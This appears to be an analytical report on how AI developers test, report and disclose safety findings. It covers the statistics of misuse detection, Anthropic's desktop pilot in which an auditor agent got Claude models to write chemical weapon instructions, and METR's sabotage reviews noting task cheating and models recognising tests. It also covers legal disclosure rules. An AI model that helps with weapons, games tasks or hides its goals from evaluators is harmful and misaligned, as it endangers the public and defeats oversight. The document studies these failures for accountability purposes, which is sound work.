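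If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, at least 85 of every 100 earlier blocks were false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through, which matters because Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

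False alarms dominate even when a classifier is accurate, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 of a million biology questions come from dangerous people, and that a classifier catches all 10 but also stops 1% of the rest:

false alarms ≈ 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Only about one block in a thousand would then involve a real danger. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of misuse, and investigators reviewing all 10,010 could easily miss the ten dangerous ones.

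### The argument from silence

If many people have used a model and no public harm has followed, that seems to be evidence that the model is safe. Statistical methods can show how strong this evidence is.

Suppose each use has the same small probability p of leading to an incident, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no incident in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits reasonably well with the silence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

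(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10 million uses without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3 per 10 million uses, according to what statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule also applies to the contractor review. Staff read 30 randomly chosen transcripts out of 378 from red-teaming and found nothing clearly concerning, so up to about 10% (3/30) of the full set, or roughly 38 transcripts, could still have been concerning.

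This bound assumes that someone would notice every incident. If people notice an incident, and connect it with the model, only with probability d, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If no one has noticed an incident in 10 million uses, and each incident has a 2% chance of being noticed, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 15 per million uses. At that rate, there could have been 150 incidents without anyone noticing one.

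Nobody knows the value of d. It is probably high when someone boasts online about getting a forbidden answer, and much lower when a doctor mistakes a poisoning for an illness. Anthropic observes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak, because the virus circulates naturally. Even after an obvious attack, the police might never learn which AI model the attacker used, especially if the provider kept no record.

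### Why silence reveals little about a rare catastrophe

Neither bound helps much with an event such as a pandemic attack. Multiplying the first one by the number of uses gives 3, however large that number is:

n × 3/n = 3

A year without such an attack therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year, and nobody thought the rate was that high.

The probabilities that worry experts are far smaller. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company put the chance that a given state or group attempts a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten actors, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which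 matches the overall range in his account. He thinks even the upper figure is too low.

That upper figure works out at about 0.2% a year. To show from silence alone that the rate was no higher than this, the world would have to go a very long time without an attack:

3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 years

One year without an incident is very weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, because the chance of such a year is 99.8% if the higher estimate is right and almost 100% if the lower one is.

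Counting every conversation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Someone asking Claude for a soup recipe isn't trying to start a pandemic, so n should count only serious attempts by people who might succeed. If 10 million uses included 20 such attempts and all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 15% per attempt (3/20), not 3 in 10 million.

A group that began planning an attack with a model's help in March might need years to carry it out, so a lack of public incidents in April would also not show whether such a group existed. By the time a lack of incidents became informative, the developer would probably have replaced the model with a stronger one.

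### METR's remark about Opus 4.6

METR used a version of this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do.

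This is sound as far as it goes. Huge numbers of people try out a new model, many of them hoping to find something surprising, and they would probably have exposed a common fault or a large hidden ability quite soon. Suppose METR had started with a 10% suspicion that the tests had missed a serious problem, and that such a problem had an 80% chance of coming to light within those weeks. After a quiet start, the suspicion should fall to about 2%:

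(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

If the problem had only a 5% chance of causing a public incident, the absence of incidents would lower its estimated probability only from 10% to about 9.5%. A model that behaved badly only in rare circumstances, or avoided attracting attention, would be a problem of this kind. METR treated the weeks without public incidents as one piece of evidence among several, which seems about right.

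The argument is weaker for misuse, which METR was not assessing, because people who find an impressive new ability usually want to share it, while a criminal who gets useful help has strong reason to hide it. The contractor gap was also open during Opus 4.6's first weeks on the market, and Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

Evidence from real use also can't support a decision to release a model, because it becomes available only after release. Opus 4.5 was already on sale when the desktop pilot found its weakness, and until then a lack of public incidents would have counted in its favour.

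## How developers report these findings, and how outsiders check them

Outsiders know about the desktop pilot because Anthropic chose to publish it, and many first heard of it from a news story. The headlines left out several facts from Anthropic's full account, most of which were already missing from the company's own system card.

### From two cases to a headline

Anthropic's full account takes up two short paragraphs far into the Opus 4.6 system card, which it had published by February 6, 2026. The company described the mustard gas spreadsheet and the gang's accounts, called the investigations a small pilot, and explained that its auditor agent had elicited the mustard gas instructions. It also reported similar results for Opus 4.5.

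About twenty pages earlier, in a list of key findings, Anthropic summarised all this in two sentences. It named both models but described the pilot only as "newly-developed evaluations", and left out the auditor, the spreadsheets and the mustard gas. It also wrote that the models gave the help knowingly and "in small ways", two judgements that aren't in the full account. According to that account, Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and a reader might not call that small. The card's abstract doesn't mention the finding.

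On February 10 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which reprints the key findings word for word. Axios, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the defence news site SOFX then reported the finding as news from the sabotage report, although the finding had been public for at least four days. The table shows which facts each text includes.

| Text | It was a small pilot | An auditor agent sought the help | Opus 4.5 behaved alike | The help was small |
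|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, full account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System card, key findings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage report | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NDTV, opening and bullet points | No | No | No | No |
| SOFX, headline | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic had already removed mention of the pilot and the auditor from the passage that journalists quoted from the sabotage report, so the journalists did not cut it themselves. They could still have found both details by following the report's link to the system card.

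Axios quoted both sentences almost whole and specified "certain computer use settings", though its headline used the phrase "heinous crimes" without mentioning a test. NDTV also quoted the sentences further down, but its opening conflated the finding with a separate experiment in which Anthropic had told the model to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, so a reader could easily conclude that Opus 4.6 had turned to chemical weapons in pursuit of its own goals. NDTV also reported that prompting can correct the model's misbehaviour. Anthropic had claimed this for some of the overreach in coding, but had found that prompting did not reduce overreach on the desktop.

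SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) reports on testing in which the only user was another AI model and nobody made anything. The headline includes the important qualifier "in testing", but "assisted chemical weapon development" still suggests that somebody was developing a weapon.

Anthropic could have included the missing facts in a shorter summary. For example, it could have written that in a small pilot, an AI tester playing a malicious user got both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to help with chemical weapons and other serious crimes on a simulated desktop.

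### A misuse finding in a report about sabotage

Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes by itself inside an organisation, such as altering the results of safety research or hiding a weakness in important code. The introduction to its sabotage report excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, so helping a user with a chemical weapon at their request doesn't count as sabotage. Such help appears in the report only because Anthropic reprinted all the key findings of its alignment assessment, which covers both misuse and harm that the model starts.

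Readers could wrongly conclude from this that Opus 4.6 began working on chemical weapons without a request, or that Anthropic had judged the danger of such misuse to be "very low but not negligible". That is the report's overall rating, and it covers only sabotage. Axios explained that the assessment concerned models acting largely without bad intentions from humans, and then wrote that Anthropic considers "this risk" low. Because the headline was about heinous crimes, many readers will have taken "this risk" to mean the crimes. NDTV applied the rating to the model as a whole.

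Anthropic had some reason to include misuse in the list. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation but carries them out when operating a computer has learned its values less consistently than its developer hoped, and that matters for sabotage too. But Anthropic did not explain this connection when it introduced the list, and went on to describe the exceptions to good behaviour as largely overeagerness and the aggressive pursuit of goals that users had worded strongly. It could have prevented much of the confusion with a sentence above the list explaining which findings concerned misuse and why they were included.

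### What Anthropic withholds

Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports when publishing it would make misuse easier, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Anthropic (2025) used nearly the same wording in its pilot sabotage report. It showed METR all the text redacted from that report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 report, it promised its internal Stress-Testing Team and some external reviewers access to the redacted text.

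The public version of that report has five redactions. Anthropic labels four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR, which read the originals, found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

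Other cuts are harder to judge from outside. In the broader risk report that Anthropic also published in February, the table of contents lists an entire appendix as redacted, including its title. The company removed a whole incident from its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and messages, and asked it whether a draft of that report left out or redacted too much. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that began by disclosing its own conflict of interest and described the section it had examined as candid and largely faithful. The review also criticized the removal of the incident, which it described as among the most informative about the models' alignment, and said Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.

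Anthropic published this objection and called the model's criticisms fair, but it did not restore the incident. Although an AI model reviewing its own developer is hardly an independent check, the public learned from its objection that the missing incident mattered, which they could not have learned from the redaction alone.

Nuclear results are missing for another reason. The US National Nuclear Security Administration shares so little with Anthropic that the company probably couldn't publish the full results.

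Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the failure rates for the desktop pilot. Withholding the transcript of the mustard gas case and the auditor's messages is sensible, because the transcript would contain the instructions the model should have refused to write, and the messages could guide someone who wanted the same result.

Publishing the failure rate, by contrast, would not give anyone technical knowledge. A report that an auditor got harmful help in, say, 6 of 80 sessions might encourage an attacker to keep trying on a desktop, but Anthropic had already announced that models were easier to misuse there. The same card described in general terms how some harmful requests had succeeded in text, which is more useful to an attacker than a percentage. Anthropic could also have safely published the number of sessions, how many concerned each type of crime, and how often the same scenarios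 succeeded in text. The danger of spreading hazardous detail therefore doesn't explain why these figures are missing. More likely, the pilot was too small and informal to produce numbers that Anthropic trusted, in which case it could have published them with that warning.

Confidential access could solve part of the problem. An outside chemist could read the transcript under a nondisclosure agreement and report only whether the instructions were accurate, how much they added to public sources, and whether the model's reasoning showed that it understood the request. The public would learn what "knowingly" and "in small ways" meant without seeing the instructions. Anthropic had a similar arrangement with METR, but it covered sabotage.

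### METR's two reviews

METR began its official review on February 11, after Anthropic had released the model and the report, so its conclusions could not affect the release decision. A small team discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and asked for more information on more than two dozen points. METR also received the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and drew on its own tests of Claude models. It does not list transcripts from the desktop pilot among the materials it received.

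METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report and shared the new version on March 3, and METR wrote a second review. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it.

Both reviews agree with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. But METR was less satisfied with the reasoning, which it rated separately from its agreement with each claim.

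| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| The overall sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agrees, with significant issues in the reasoning | Unchanged |
| Current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Mostly agrees, with significant issues | Agrees, and finds the reasoning sufficient |
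| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees, and finds the reasoning sufficient | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain, with significant issues | Unchanged |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agrees, with significant issues | Unchanged |

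The largest disagreement was about whether the alignment tests would catch a problem. METR expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and wanted a deeper study of how this affected the model's behaviour. It also listed bad behaviour from various tests. For example, it had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models. METR thought other problems of similar severity might have gone unnoticed.

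METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. METR points out that three of them had originally said such a replacement was likely within three months, with better tools around the model, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. There may have been a good reason, such as a misunderstood question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

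Private access also revealed weaknesses that a reader of the public report would have missed. Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that its automated scan of training tasks, which looked for any that might reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had reviewed those by hand, and METR found this largely reassuring.

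Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues from its second review, but both main objections remained. METR's confidence in the overall verdict depended partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident.

METR's reviews were not fully independent. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check them for sensitive information before publication. It also had a general right to veto them, but did not use it. METR hopes to remove this right from future agreements. METR reworded one minor point about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5, and says that none of its main conclusions relied on the information it took out.

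None of this tested the chemical weapons finding. METR's list of clearly misaligned behaviour includes the model's overeagerness on the desktop but not its help with misuse, because the sabotage report excluded misuse from its argument. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's broader February risk report, but not of the section on chemical and biological weapons. Readers told that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports" could easily assume that it had checked the weapons claims too.

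### What government institutes publish

Anthropic says it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR on external evaluations. For Opus 4.6, the public saw the two government institutes' work mainly through Anthropic's system card.

The UK institute wrote its own summary, which Anthropic published. Besides its figures on evaluation awareness, the institute reported that it had tested an early snapshot for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might commit sabotage extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught. It later told Anthropic that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model too.

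The card gives the aim and duration of the US centre's biological red teaming of the same model, but not the result. The reader can't tell whether the centre found nothing worrying, found something that Anthropic fixed, or asked the company to keep the results private.

The two institutes have been more open in the past. In late 2024 they published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with sections on biology and hacking. These reports let readers see a government tester's findings in its own words. A summary inside a company's document can do the same, as the UK one shows, but the company decides whether to include it.

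### What the law requires

The desktop pilot revealed a serious weakness in a model already on sale, but the test ran in a sandbox and nobody was hurt. Disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report incidents quickly, and to write risk assessments whether or not anything has gone wrong. A result like this would normally belong in a risk assessment rather than an incident report.

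The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models dates from July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator can therefore see the kind of material that Anthropic kept out of its system card. The public sees less, because companies have to publish a summary only to the extent that it helps to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Signatories must also report serious incidents, but an incident counts only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

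California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model helping with chemical or biological weapons (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of these risks when they release a new model. They may redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions in general terms.

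A summary of that kind doesn't have to mention any particular test. Anthropic could probably have complied by reporting that Opus 4.6 fell below its weapons threshold, without mentioning spreadsheets.

The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the events it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Developers don't have to report a model's failure to refuse misuse if it causes no harm. They also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. California exempts reports under the act from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law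 to obtain them.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. Pozza, Scott and White note that an important difference remains, since developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

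| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Applies to companies that sign it | In force | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
| Is a harmful answer in a sandbox a reportable incident? | No | No | Probably not, given its similarity to California's law |
| Where would the result appear? | In the model report to the AI Office, if the test is relevant to the risk assessment | In the published summary, if the developer includes it | Probably as in California |
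| Would the public see it? | Perhaps, in a summary | Perhaps, in a summary | Perhaps, in a summary |

Of the three, only the European code gives an official a good chance of seeing a transcript like the ones from the pilot. Even there, five random samples from a large evaluation could easily miss a rare failure. If 2% of sessions went badly, the chance that five samples would include at least one of them is about 10%:

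1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

Legislators can also ask companies for details directly, but they may not get full answers. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information about the incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked real websites during tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including which events the company had disclosed and to whom, what prompts the models had received, and what their reasoning showed. The letter also says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. thezvi had presented the same number as the number of times a model had unintended internet access, which is a much more alarming claim.

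Anthropic (2026) itself proposed stricter rules in a June policy framework. Developers would have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. Whether this would have covered the desktop pilot depends on how much detail developers would have to publish, since "findings" could mean only a statement of whether a model crossed a threshold.

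Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an external review of the company's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi argues that it should for the next.

### How other developers compare

Anthropic publishes unusually specific accounts of its own failures, such as the desktop cases and the eleven months without biological classifiers on contractors' chats. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's rivals could have fewer failures, look for them less or say less about them, and outsiders can't tell which from the public record.

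OpenAI's documents often give more useful numbers. Its card for ChatGPT agent gives scores and human baselines, and explains that the High rating was a precaution. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra with refusal rates for each configuration, so readers could see how rarely the model itself had refused before OpenAI fixed the problem. Outsiders can learn more from such rates than from two striking cases from an unknown number of attempts. But journalists, not OpenAI, told the public about the ChatGPT users asking for help with poisons and biological weapons.

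Google publishes a model card and a separate report on its danger thresholds. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information about CBRN weapons, but that its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help attackers significantly. This conclusion doesn't describe any individual failure. Google has sometimes published late, as in spring 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing the model card.

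The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a safety assessment that September, with a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The company acknowledged that people could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when an external risk control system was running. However, DeepSeek had made the model's weights freely available eight months before the assessment appeared, so anyone could run R1 without that system.
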